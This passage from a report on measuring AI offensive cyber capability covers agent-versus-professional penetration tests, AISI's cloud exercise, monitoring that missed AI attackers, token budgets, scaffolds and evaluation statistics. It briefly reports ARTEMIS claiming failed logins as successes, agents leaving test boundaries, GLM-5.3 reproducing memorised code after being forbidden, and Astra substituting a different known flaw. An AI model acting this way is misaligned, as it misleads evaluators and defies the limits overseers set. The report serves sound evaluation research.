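The agents and the professionals also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool with a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS struggled to use. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that no professional managed to exploit. Their browsers would not load the server's outdated login page, while ARTEMIS connected from the command line. ARTEMIS also reported some logins as successful when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

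The professionals found 49 different valid flaws in total, most of which were found by only one or two people each. The network may have contained many more, so nobody can calculate what share of its flaws any participant found.

The test also lacked a realistic defence, because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The models date from 2025 and are now far behind the best available, so the study is better evidence about how to run such a comparison than about who would win it today.

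### AISI's test of its own cloud platform

An organisation can avoid some of the risks of a live test by using a staging environment, a separate copy of a working system where engineers try out changes. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on the staging version of the platform where its researchers work. The copy had no real data but the same defences as the working system.

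AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data or login secrets. Its staff tried three methods:

- A coding agent read the platform's source code and reported possible weaknesses.
- An autonomous agent attacked the staging environment from a researcher's account.
- A security researcher worked with a model, approved each of its actions and followed up the best leads by hand.

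Reading the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws. But it took the most human time overall, because experienced engineers had to check the reports. Many of the problems were less serious than reported, or impossible to exploit. In some cases another part of the system already prevented the attack, or AISI had deliberately accepted the risk.

Both of the other methods found a flaw that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack with less than £150 of usage, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

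The exercise also tested whether real monitoring systems would detect an AI attacker. A basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one detected some of it, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to obtain login rights. Detection might be harder on the working platform, where the agent's activity would be mixed with that of many real researchers.

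AISI's account is strong evidence that models can find serious mistakes in a defended cloud system that the system's own engineers had overlooked. It includes no success rates or human comparison, so it can't show how reliably a model would do this or whether a human specialist would have found the same flaw in two weeks.

### A search across government code

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a larger exercise that used open-ended search. In weekly sessions over a month, staff from nine UK government organisations used AI models to look for flaws in their public code. They reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model usage, about £32 per finding.

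That price isn't the cost of finding a new, confirmed vulnerability, because staff already knew about some of the problems and had other protections in place. The centre doesn't say how many of the 407 were new or how many were critical, though it reports that the organisations fixed all the critical ones. One would have let an outsider run code on a government project's automated build system by posting a specially written comment.

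Each team could build its own tools, which made sense for finding flaws but makes the results hard to compare. One team had several AI agents challenge each other's conclusions, while another ran conventional scanners and then asked models to investigate the results. As in AISI's exercise, models produced possible findings much faster than people could check them, so the cost of model usage is a poor guide to the total cost of such a search.

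### Permission, liability and disclosure

Testing on a real network requires preparation that a simulator doesn't. Lin and colleagues needed approval from an ethics board, the professionals' consent to screen recordings, and an agreed list of subnets that participants could attack. The university's disclosure policy gave testers safe harbour, a promise of legal protection if they followed its rules. The university could make that promise only for itself, so the study placed cloud providers and other outside companies off limits. It also excluded university systems outside the agreed subnets.

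Even a harmless-looking action, such as scanning a large network, can overload services and cause an outage. A member of the research team watched each agent throughout and could stop it, while someone from the IT department monitored the network. At the $60 an hour assumed earlier, two people watching a 16-hour run would cost $1,920, about twice the model costs of the stronger version of ARTEMIS. Lin and colleagues saw no agent leave the agreed scope.

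AISI's *Incident Report* and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledge that agents in some tests acted outside the intended boundaries in 2026, and that evaluators tightened isolation. OpenAI has said it will review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, including their isolation, monitoring, handling of login details and conditions for stopping. It also plans clearer rules about whom to notify when something goes wrong. Agreeing these terms adds to the cost of a test before the first run.

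When a test uncovers an unknown flaw, evaluators normally report it privately and give the developer time to fix it before publishing the details. Irregular and OpenAI both did this with Astra's discoveries. This practice protects users, but until the details are published, other researchers can't check how difficult the flaws were to find or how serious they are.

Disclosure also limits reuse, because a task no longer measures discovery once its flaw is public. Evaluators could preserve the task by keeping the flaw secret, but that would leave the product's users exposed. They can still use an old version of the software to test whether a model can exploit a known flaw, but that is a different skill. The university network is even harder to reuse, because its staff fixed every flaw the study identified.

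Planting new flaws in familiar open-source software would avoid the need for disclosure, but a model may remember the original code and can then look for the lines that have changed. Irregular tried this method with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Cutting off the internet doesn't prevent this, and in separate tests GLM-5.3 kept reproducing remembered code after Irregular explicitly forbade it.

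Tests built on published flaws have a similar problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In one task it couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated, so it assembled a new set of 20 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended.

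## How budget and design choices change a cyber evaluation's result

Testing a model on newly published flaws reduces the chance that it remembers the answers, but two evaluators can still get different results from the same model on the same task. One may let it work ten times as long, or give it better tools. A score therefore reflects both the model and the test conditions, and changing the conditions can affect the score as much as changing the model.

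### What a larger token budget buys

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and the token budget is the most text a model may process in one run. In its March 2026 study of The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The improvement was log-linear, meaning that multiplying the budget by a given factor always adds about the same amount to the score:

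$$\text{score} = a + b\,\log_{10} T$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $b$ is the gain from a tenfold increase. If a model completes 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens and 59% more with 100 million, it completes about 15.6 steps with the larger budget. Each doubling adds about 1.7 steps, and gaining another 5.8 steps would take a total of a billion tokens. AISI saw no levelling off within the budgets it tested, though the gains must eventually stop because the range has only 32 steps.

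If a model's success rate is still rising at the token cap, a failure at the cap shows only that the model didn't succeed within that budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million would have reported that the model almost always fails. Its success rate rises by about 5.4 percentage points each time the budget doubles, so if that trend continued, it would reach 50% at around 650 million tokens.

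Small token budgets used to affect results less, because older models soon got stuck. AISI and Irregular found that models released from November 2025 onward could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the point where more tokens stop helping. On 71 private capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, probably because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stuck early in the attack and Claude Mythos Preview was already completing most of it. In other fields the gains can be tiny. Raising the budget on SWE-Bench Pro from 16 million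 to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

A failure is more informative when the curve is flat, because more of the same effort probably wouldn't have helped, though other tools or rules still might. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers. This raised success by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they weren't. The cyber tests also told models when they had succeeded, which a real attacker may not always know.

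A single run is affordable even with a large budget. At AISI's cap of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. A full evaluation costs more because it needs many tasks and several attempts at each. Irregular suggests choosing a cap by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, if ten attempts at $2 each produce one success, the cost per success is $20. It falls to about $14 if ten attempts at $10 produce seven successes, and rises to $50 if ten at $40 produce eight. The middle budget best indicates what an attack would cost, but the largest shows more of what the model can do.

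### Time horizons under a fixed cap

AISI also measures cyber time horizons, on the same principle as METR's software horizons but at the stricter 80% success rate. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over the years. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes under that cap. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

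AISI revised its estimated doubling time from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model would have moved the new estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

The token cap has a large effect on these numbers. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the horizon of the leading models rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, an increase that large would take about 13 months of progress. Progress among models released over the previous year also looks about 60% faster with the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

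A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. These longer tasks are also where newer models have the most to gain. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI keeps the low cap because without it the models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. The horizon is the task length at which success falls to 80%, so calculating it requires tasks long enough for models to fail. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it.

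Six successes on six different tasks are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54% on tasks of that length, by the calculation for a perfect record. The 80% horizon could therefore be below eight hours or far above 12. Any estimate from a fitted curve depends mostly on the curve's assumed shape. Running the same six tasks again wouldn't help much. The token cap makes models fail some tasks again, but the result then depends partly on how efficiently a model uses tokens. Longer tasks would be better, but they are expensive to build and to time.

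Horizons from different evaluators are also hard to compare. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research estimated a horizon of about three hours for the leading models of early 2026. Lyptus used different tasks from AISI and measured the horizon at a 50% success rate with 2 million tokens, so its figure doesn't conflict with AISI's.

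### When the scaffold supplies the skill

Anthropic tested its models on a simulation of the 2017 breach of Equifax, a US credit-reporting company. With only a command line and standard attack tools, Claude Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and stopped without scanning the target network. When given a toolkit called Incalmo, the same model broke in and copied all 48 database files.

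Incalmo turns a general instruction, such as moving to another machine, into detailed commands, and it also chooses and runs the exploit. Sonnet 3.5's success is therefore evidence that it could plan an attack, but not that it knew how to exploit the flaw. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded without Incalmo in two of five trials, which is compatible with a success rate from 5% to 85%. On five of Anthropic's nine ranges, it made no meaningful progress without Incalmo.

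In 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models in its Cyber Weapon Index. Each model controlled an attacking machine without extra software to help it. Claude Mythos came first with 80 points, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reported Booz Allen's claim that Sonnet 5 matched Mythos when it had an attack harness, another name for a scaffold.

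Booz Allen's original report, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), doesn't support that figure. It states only that, with a harness, "Claude Sonnet rivaled Claude Mythos' performance". It gives no new score, rank or number of runs, and doesn't specify which version of Sonnet the firm used.

The index also averages two scores, one for progress through a network attack and one for finding flaws in compiled software. Mythos scored 86 and 74, and Sonnet 5 scored 27 and 0. If the harness had raised Sonnet 5's attack score to 86 and left its flaw-finding score at 0, its index score would have been 43, enough for fourth place. Booz Allen may have meant that Sonnet matched Mythos only at attacking networks. Anthropic's results make a large scaffold effect plausible, but Booz Allen has not published a second ranking that would show its size. Booz Allen's October update covers 30 models, with Claude Opus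 5 first, and still tests them without additional scaffolding.

That update also illustrates another test condition, the tester's level of access. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused attack requests because Booz Allen lacked special access to them. A low attack score can therefore come from refusals, and someone with the right access might get a very different result.

Scaffolds don't always change success rates much. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by at most 8 points, but changed the tokens used per solved task by up to 40 times. Under a cap of 10 million tokens, a scaffold that needs half a million to solve a task would succeed, while one that needs 20 million would fail. In security contests where agents attack and defend at once, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity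 AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, reported that a good match between model and scaffold could change performance by a factor of up to 2.6.

### More ranges or more runs

Suppose an evaluator can afford twelve runs and wants to know how often an agent would succeed on a certain kind of network. The agent's true success rate differs between ranges, with variance $B$. Results also differ between runs in the same range, with average variance $W$. The average of $n$ runs in one randomly chosen range has variance $B + W/n$, since repeated runs average out only the second part. Averaging over $m$ independent ranges divides the whole by $m$:

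$$\text{variance} = \frac{B}{m} + \frac{W}{mn}$$

This example uses $B = 0.09$ and $W = 0.16$, which fit an agent that succeeds half the time overall and whose success rate in any one range typically differs from that average by 30 percentage points. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

| Twelve runs | Variance from ranges | Variance from runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
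| 12 in one range | 0.0900 | 0.0133 | 0.32 |
| 3 in each of four ranges | 0.0225 | 0.0133 | 0.19 |
| 1 in each of twelve ranges | 0.0075 | 0.0133 | 0.14 |

Even a million runs in one range would leave a standard error of 0.30.

Repeating exam questions removes only part of the variance in the average score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller also found that treating related questions as independent made the standard error on one reading test a third of what it should have been.

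Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 runs and estimated how reliably benchmarks rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding similar tasks to a benchmark, even without limit, would raise its reliability by at most 0.10, because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The benchmarks ranked fixed pairs of model and scaffold much more reliably, at 0.94 or above. An evaluator therefore needs to decide whether the claim is about a model or about a model with a particular scaffold.

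New ranges cost more than new runs, so twelve ranges with one run each may be unaffordable. Let a range cost $E$ and a run cost $R$. A budget $C$ pays for $m = C/(E + nR)$ ranges, which makes the variance

$$\frac{1}{C}\left(B + \frac{W}{n}\right)(E + nR) = \frac{1}{C}\left(BE + WR + nBR + \frac{WE}{n}\right)$$

Only the last two terms depend on $n$. One rises with it and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

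$$n = \sqrt{\frac{E\,W}{R\,B}}$$

If a range costs $20,000 and a run costs $200, the best number of runs per range is about 13. If the range costs $500, the best number is about two. Medical researchers use the same rule to decide how many patients to recruit at each clinic. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* applies the rule to repeated measurements. In its example, the best number is four per person, but three would cost only 3% more. Evaluators can therefore use rough guesses for the rule's inputs without losing much.

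Evaluators can't estimate $B$, the variance between ranges, from any number of runs on one range. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes on Zero Energy are therefore very weak evidence about other networks. With several ranges, $B$ is roughly the variance of the ranges' success rates minus $W/n$, where $W$ is the variance between runs on the same range and $n$ is the number of runs per range. Suppose an agent gets three runs on each of four ranges and succeeds in 3, 3, 1 and 0 of them. The success rates have a variance of 0.25 and $W \approx 0.08$, so $B$ is about $0.25 - 0.03 = 0.22$. Four ranges give only a very rough estimate, but it shows that the choice of range matters.

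Using only a few ranges also makes the usual error bars too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using these error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, especially when the results come in groups. A standard error of 0.19 gives a usual 95% interval of plus or minus 37 points. Accounting for the fact that the spread was estimated from only four ranges widens the interval to about plus or minus 60 points, which is nearly useless for predicting a success rate.

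Evaluators can lower $E$ by sharing or reusing ranges. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) provides an open set of several ranges and reports large differences between runs. AISI's *Inspect Cyber* is free software that builds variants of a test from two configuration files and helps check that a solution exists. But ten variants of one network share its design, so they provide less evidence than ten separately designed networks. A range can also become too easy before it has been used enough to justify its cost. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying of Zero Energy that "it was solved the first time we used it".

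### Finished attacks and completed steps

On a range with a planted path, evaluators must also choose whether to count complete attacks or average the number of steps completed. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, every step is equally hard, and the agent stops at its first failure.

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
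| 99% | 27.2 | 73% |

Going from 95% to 99% less than doubles the step count but nearly quadruples the number of complete attacks. Results on The Last Ones follow a similar pattern. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven attempts in ten.

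Step counts are more useful for weak agents, because nearly all of them would score zero if only full completion counted. Once agents often finish, the completion rate matters more, because an attacker who completes 31 steps may still fail to get the data.

Steps aren't equally hard. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a method for rating how difficult each step is for people before any model attempts it. In a ten-step example based on a Russian espionage group, moving to a second machine scores 3.4 and collecting files there scores 0.8, and difficulty rises roughly exponentially with the score. Counting each as one step hides that difference. Recording where agents stop is more informative than counting the steps they complete, although evaluators can do this only for routes they anticipated, as with FrontierCyber's partial-progress markers.

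### Public and private tasks

Public tasks are cheap, and anyone can check a result or compare it with earlier ones, but the tasks quickly become too easy. *extending cyber task horizons* (2025) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of a set of Cybench tasks on the first attempt in late 2025. Private tasks stay difficult for longer and are less exposed to contamination, but outsiders have to trust the evaluator's description of them.

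Booz Allen tested models' ability to find flaws in two programs. Models of all kinds scored close to the maximum on a small program with a planted flaw, a setup Booz Allen considers typical of conventional benchmarks. On a large real program with a previously unknown flaw, it reports that a group of nine leading models all scored zero. Because the programs also differed in size, the gap can't be attributed to novelty alone. To isolate the effect of novelty, evaluators need to separately score public and private tasks of similar difficulty.

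### A plan for a small evaluator

Suppose a small organisation has $50,000 to measure how well one new model, using one scaffold, attacks small companies' networks. The prices below are assumptions unless a source is named.

It starts with 60 short tasks, 40 public and 20 new and private, and makes three attempts at each. AISI has used a larger version of this design, with 70 tasks and five attempts at each. At AISI's average of $10 a run, the attempts cost $1,800, and writing the private tasks costs another $5,000. If difficulty is spread evenly, as in Miller's example, the average score is accurate to within about 9 points. Running these tasks first also exposes a broken scaffold before the expensive runs begin.

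Most of the money goes to ranges. Adapting an open range or building a simple one costs $6,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 for 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security, so a cap of 100 million means about $230 per run. Machine time, resetting and an hour of grading bring this to $300. With the earlier values of $B$ and $W$, the best number of runs per range is

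$$n = \sqrt{\frac{6{,}000 \times 0.16}{300 \times 0.09}} \approx 6$$

Four ranges with six runs each cost $31,200. The same money could buy other combinations.

| Ranges | Runs in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 14 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.17 |

Three ranges are almost as good as four, so the study would still work if the fourth were delayed. The ranges should come from different designers and differ in layout, software and defences. At least one should have no planted attack path. For the others, the evaluator records complete attacks and the step where each failed run stopped.

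It also records how many tokens each success took, so one set of runs gives the success rate at every budget up to 100 million tokens. If runs are still succeeding near that limit, two failed attempts are worth retrying with 300 million tokens, at about $760 each. Three runs per range with a different scaffold cost another $3,600. These are too few to measure the scaffold's effect precisely, but they could reveal an effect as large as Incalmo's.

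| Part of the plan | Cost |
|---|---|
| 60 short tasks, three attempts each | $6,800 |
| Four ranges, six runs each | $31,200 |
| Second scaffold, three runs per range | $3,600 |
| Two runs with a larger budget | $1,520 |
| One test on a real system | $6,000 |
| Total | $49,120 |

The plan's four ranges are too few to estimate the success rate on small-company networks with any precision. Reducing the standard error to 10 points would take about twelve ranges and $94,000, which is a good reason for small evaluators to share ranges. The four ranges are better suited to comparing models. Running an older model on all of them costs only another $7,200, and because both models attempt the same ranges, differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

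The last $6,000 pays for a test on a partner organisation's staging system, covering $1,200 of model use and 80 hours of staff time. The test needs the same permission, agreed scope and supervision as the one on the university network. One test is too few to produce a success rate, but it can show what the ranges left out. For example, if the agent gets in through a badly configured cloud account and none of the four ranges has cloud services, the next range should include them.
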